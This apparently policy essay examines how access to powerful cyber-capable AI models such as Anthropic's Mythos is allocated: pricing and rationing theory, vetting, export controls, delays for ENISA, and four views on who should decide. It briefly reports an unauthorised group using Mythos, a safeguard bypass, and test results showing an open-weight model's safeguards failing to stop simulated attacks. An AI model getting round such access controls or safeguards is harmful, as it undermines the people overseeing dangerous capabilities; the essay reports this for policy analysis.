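Suppose four organisations share 24 units of a model's time. At the market price, being rich raises an organisation's purchase by 2 units from the average, and being poor lowers it by 2. High need also raises the purchase and low need lowers it, by 1 unit if needs are similar or by 3 if they differ widely.

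| Organisation | Price, similar needs | Price, very different needs | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Rich, low need | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Poor, high need | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Poor, low need | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Under pricing, a rich organisation with low need gets more access than a poor one with high need when their needs are similar, so equal shares do better. If their needs differ widely, the poor organisation gets more, and pricing does better than equal shares.

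A bank can spend thousands of times as much on an AI scan of its code as a volunteer who maintains a free software library. This gap is a reason for equal shares, but the bank also has far more code to check, and a cap that suited the volunteer would stop the bank almost at once. Weitzman notes that the best two-price schedule must do at least as well as a single price or a ration. Free credits for small projects and an ordinary price for all other use come close to such a schedule.

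The formula treats every want as worth meeting, including a ransomware gang's, so it can only help a provider divide a capability among people it already trusts. It also leaves out what happens to the money customers pay, which Weitzman warns may matter more than anything in the model. He still thinks the question is the right one for goods, such as security, that a society wants people to have regardless of income.

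### Queues and paperwork

Sah (1987), in *Queues, Rations, and Market*, compared how rich and poor people fare under rations, queues and open markets. The poor did best with an equal ration they could sell, followed by a ration they could not sell, then a queue, and did worst in an open market. The rich did best in the open market. A queue is better than a market for the poor because an hour in line costs a low-paid person less in lost wages. A ration they can sell is better still, because they can earn money from the part they can't afford to use.

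A provider of a dual-use model can't offer allowances that users can sell, even though that system is best for the poor. An approved user could then pass the capability on to anyone, which the provider bans resale to prevent.

An online waitlist doesn't have the advantage of Sah's queue either. Nobody has to stand in line, so the list favors people who hear about it first. If a provider admits 1,000 people a week in order of application, someone who joins behind 50,000 others waits almost a year. Drawing names at random from everyone who applied in the first month would be fairer, as long as each person could enter only once.

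Vetting favours applicants who already have formal records. A talented freelancer may lack the annual report and compliance office that a bank has. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for the lowest tier of its cybersecurity programme, however skilled they are.

Even approved users may be unable to start work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined 15 schemes that offered academics advanced AI or computing power on 19 September 2026. Of the ten that qualified for the study, AI companies ran six, universities or groups of universities ran three, and a public agency ran one. Lavinda expected many hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, but found just three across the ten schemes. Nine schemes stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution.

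The schemes were much vaguer about what happened after an award. Six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it. In eight or nine, depending on the round of coding, the terms did not clearly establish that a researcher could start the planned work without further action by their institution. This last count is uncertain because it includes unclear cases and because the two rounds of coding, both done with the help of a language model, agreed only modestly on it.

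Lavinda also followed one of her own awards, a workspace for 25 people at an American university. The university required a review even of free tools. She asked for one, received an automatic ticket, and had no substantive reply after 18 days. A provider can therefore count 25 places as awarded while the team still lacks permission to use them, though one case can't show how common such delays are. A university that already has a contract with the provider and a settled review process can start much sooner.

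### Who went without Mythos in the United States

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that CISA, the American agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from hackers, had no access to Mythos Preview two weeks after the launch, although an unauthorised group had been using it since the first day. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was reportedly already using it. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Trump administration at the time, which may or may not have affected its choice of who got access.

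Putting Microsoft and Apple ahead of CISA made some sense, because they write the software that most people use. But CISA warns hospitals and utilities about flaws, and it could have prepared them for a surge of patches. Outsiders had no good way to judge the rest of the selection, because Anthropic had not published a full list of partners.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. They wanted it for commercial reasons as well as for defence. Mythos models are much better than those on general sale at turning flaws into working attacks, so a security firm with access can offer clients a service that rivals without it will struggle to match. Lobbying favours firms that can afford it, even when access itself costs nothing extra.

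### Who went without abroad

In April, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it could not test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. Gizmodo quoted a spokesperson for the Dutch agency as saying that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details".

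Euro-area finance ministers demanded access after learning that no EU institution could see what the model was finding, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Japan and Australia asked for briefings.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait even after Anthropic agreed to admit it. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Eleven days later, US export controls delayed its access. Some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, as Constantin reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). On 1 July, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation had still not turned into "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify'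 Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic by then had a newer version, 5.1, which the agency still could not use. Anthropic had also begun letting any customer of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, so the public could already buy part of what ENISA had been waiting for.

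Anthropic was already slower than OpenAI to give the EU access before American export controls added to the delay. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says Anthropic had earlier turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

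The June controls alarmed politicians far beyond Brussels. Fortune (2026) describes them as the first time Washington had effectively used its "kill switch" over American AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the best models is "a privilege granted by the producing state". Few countries can build their own, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models, and the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year.

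### Lacking the tool or lacking a defence

An organisation without Mythos may still be protected by repairs that others make. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, whether or not they have access to Mythos. Suppose a hospital's systems contain 100 serious flaws, 70 in products that other companies maintain and 30 in its own settings and home-made software. If Glasswing partners fix 40 of the 70, the hospital can get those repairs by installing updates. With access to Mythos, its own staff might find and fix another 20. Lack of access would therefore leave 20 more flaws unfixed, while failing to install updates would leave 40.

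Many excluded organisations need other help more urgently than they need a stronger model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A small hospital with those problems would probably gain more from an extra technician than from a stronger model. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, told governments to budget for patching and said rich countries must find a way to help poorer ones defend themselves, because attackers will use any big weakness in a connected financial system.

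Lack of access does the most harm to organisations whose software nobody else examines. A small country's tax office may run a system that one local contractor wrote 20 years ago, and no American company has a reason to scan it. If attackers get a strong model before the tax office does, nobody else's patches will protect the system.

Of the agencies that complained, the Dutch one wanted details of the flaws, which Anthropic or the affected companies could have shared in confidence without giving anyone access to the model. The German agency wanted to test what the model could do, which required access.

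### Remedies and their limits

Credits help defenders who can't afford the tokens. Anthropic set aside $35 million for open-source security in August, which would pay for 140,000 scans at $250 each. But it is starting with a small number of larger grants, so most projects will have to wait. OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits to teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws, which again favours established teams. It also offers free scanning, which had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April. Neither these programmes nor the Glasswing credits pay volunteers to read the resulting reports.

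Products that deliver only results, such as Claude Security, suit organisations that would never pass a strict check. According to TechInformed, OpenAI wants to reach such organisations through intermediaries, including security contractors, industry bodies and programmes that CISA supports. But the seller decides what the product does and who can buy it. Claude Security requires an Enterprise plan, which a two-person charity is unlikely to have, and an independent researcher can't study a new kind of flaw with a tool that only returns patches.

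**Automated identity checks** help people without connections. A freelancer in Nairobi can scan a passport about as quickly as a bank employee in New York, and neither needs to be known to the provider. But software can verify a passport much more easily than it can judge whether a two-person firm is competent and honest. Automation therefore works best for the lower tiers, where users can do the least harm.

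**Guarantees of access** are the main remedy that Woodward and Rogoyski propose for smaller countries. They also suggest that governments run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models as a backup, pool resources with neighbours and invest in basic security. A guarantee from Anthropic would not have helped in June, because a company can't guarantee access that its government may forbid. The government would have to make the promise too, and a later administration could break it.

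### The company chooses

All these remedies leave open who should decide who gets access, and people give four main answers. One is that the developer should decide, because it understands the model best and can withdraw access if something goes wrong. Project Glasswing worked largely this way at first. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends that the developer assess what the model can do, set a specific goal, and then rate defenders on how much depends on them and how securely they can use the model.

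The developer then picks a scheme to fit the goal. To repair widely used software quickly, it might gather a small group of the most important defenders. To improve open-source security more widely, it might let many vetted researchers write exploits under monitoring. For the most dangerous systems, a few operators, perhaps in government, could use the model to test other organisations' defences without giving those organisations access.

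These criteria favour organisations whose work protects others, which is the best justification for starting with large software companies. But the paper also calls for defenders to be more mature as models become more capable. A rural hospital can be both critical and badly defended, so its weakness counts against it when it asks for help. A scheme that tests the hospital's defences on its behalf would avoid this problem, if someone paid for it.

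Critics object to the power that selective access gives AI companies. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because their decisions can determine which security firms succeed. It adds that selective access lets the companies keep hacking tools away from criminals while making money from their models as they consider going public. The critics are right that the companies have this power. There is little evidence that either has used it to reward friends, but a company can hardly prove that it hasn't if it doesn't publish its refusals or its reasons for them. Publishing both, and letting an outside body hear appeals, would answer much of the criticism without slowing initial decisions about access.

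### Objective checks decide

OpenAI wants to replace manual decisions about access with clear criteria, and it aims to automate the process over time. Legitimate defenders "large and small" would then get access based on evidence about who they are and how they use the model. TechInformed reports that OpenAI later rejected both unrestricted release and reserving strong cyber models for a few selected organisations.

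Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending banking's "know your customer" rules to companies that rent out computing power. Any customer who rented enough to train a frontier model would have to prove their identity. The provider would keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. They preferred this to controls on chips alone because a provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

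Under Egan and Heim's proposal, as in banking, a public authority decides what companies must check and whom they must report. The proposal covers people who build models, not people who use them, but it exposes a gap in OpenAI's position, because OpenAI writes its own criteria. Even an objective rule can exclude a whole group. For example, requiring a year-old business registration excludes every new firm. Whoever writes the criteria therefore decides who gets access, even if a machine applies them. Still, applicants can see from written criteria what they lack, which they can't do when they have to lobby for an invitation.

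### A public authority decides

Anthropic, which chose the Glasswing partners, says it wants the law to settle how such decisions are made. After the June controls, it called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". It argued that defenders need a lasting and transparent process so they know whether they can rely on a model.

Toh and Jain would have independent public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who gets access. In their view, developers can set tiers quickly but nobody verifies their decisions, while legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and crude. An institute would examine each developer's evidence and certify who may use the system. An international standards body would publish the criteria, much as one already does for internet protocols.

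The United States has chosen something looser. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed a nearly identical draft that the White House had abruptly postponed in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump told officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability and gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". He also told them to design a voluntary framework in which a developer would

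- let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- choose those early partners together with the government.

Trump also ordered officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Vetting tends to miss organisations like these. But the order gives nobody a right enforceable in court, so a hospital that gets no help can't sue under it.

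The order rules out using the framework to create compulsory licences. But ten days after signing it, the government used export law to require licences for supplying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners. That gives developers a strong reason to volunteer. When Mythos 5 returned, its first users were organisations the government had approved, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes, and partners abroad had to wait. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that the government also opposed Anthropic's plan to admit more companies. By the summer, Anthropic was no longer choosing the users alone, so the "kingmaker" charge applied to the government too.

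The European Commission has claimed a narrower role. IAPP quoted its spokesman as saying that once the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, it would make sure to get access to Mythos if it needed to. That would let European officials examine a model, but would not settle which European hospitals could use it. ENISA got access the month after the powers began, though the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention compulsion.

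A law made in one country also gives people elsewhere no say in the decision. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* lists possible international alternatives, including a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but describes an arms race as more likely in the current climate. Georgieva similarly found it hard to imagine a world cybersecurity organisation at present.

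### Nobody decides

Supporters of open-weight models would avoid the question by letting anyone download them. Toh and Jain oppose this for the most capable systems but list its benefits fairly. People can run an open model privately, adapt it to languages that big companies neglect, repeat one another's research and inspect the model. They also depend less on a few suppliers, and more of the economic value goes to firms outside the leading group.

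For an excluded government, the great attraction is that no foreign official can switch the model off. The price is a weaker tool. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results alongside those of the strongest closed models, which the testers ran without their usual safeguards:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
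|---|---|---|
| Full control of a browser component, 41 known flaws | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Simulated attack completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and criminals can download it as easily as the Dutch or German agencies can. Open release therefore gives every defender and attacker the same access, and nobody can reverse it.

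Even with open release, access still depends on money and on the developer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. That is far more than a volunteer's computer has, so most people would have to pay someone else to run the model. The developer still chooses whether to publish the next model, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that governments may interfere with open release more than its supporters expect.

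### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between these four camps is about facts. The argument over open release, for example, depends on how soon open models match closed ones. If the gap is a few weeks, restricting release denies honest people a tool and gains almost nothing. Recent estimates put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, which is long enough for a well-staffed company to fix many security flaws. People who expect the gap to close will find open release more attractive than people who expect it to last.

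The case for letting companies choose who gets access depends on benefits spreading from a few chosen defenders to everyone else. That happens when Microsoft or Mozilla patches a product and customers update it. It happens much less in open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. Data on how fast hospitals and small firms install the resulting updates would help show how much they lose by being outside the programme.

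OpenAI's position holds only if simple checks can separate attackers from defenders without much human judgement. OpenAI itself seems to doubt this where the stakes are highest, since it now takes applications for its upper tier only from businesses. Figures for wrongful refusals and for misuse by approved users would test the claim directly, but neither company publishes them.

The case for a public authority depends on whether governments can decide quickly, competently and fairly. In June the American government acted within a day of learning about the bypass, but on weak evidence, and its order ended up excluding its own citizens. A critic can conclude from this that officials shouldn't hold the power, while Anthropic concludes that they already hold it and need proper rules for using it. The June intervention was improvised, so it can't show how a settled legal process would perform.

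Better data would narrow these disputes but not end them, because people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether a private company or a foreign government has any right to decide who may use the best available defenses.
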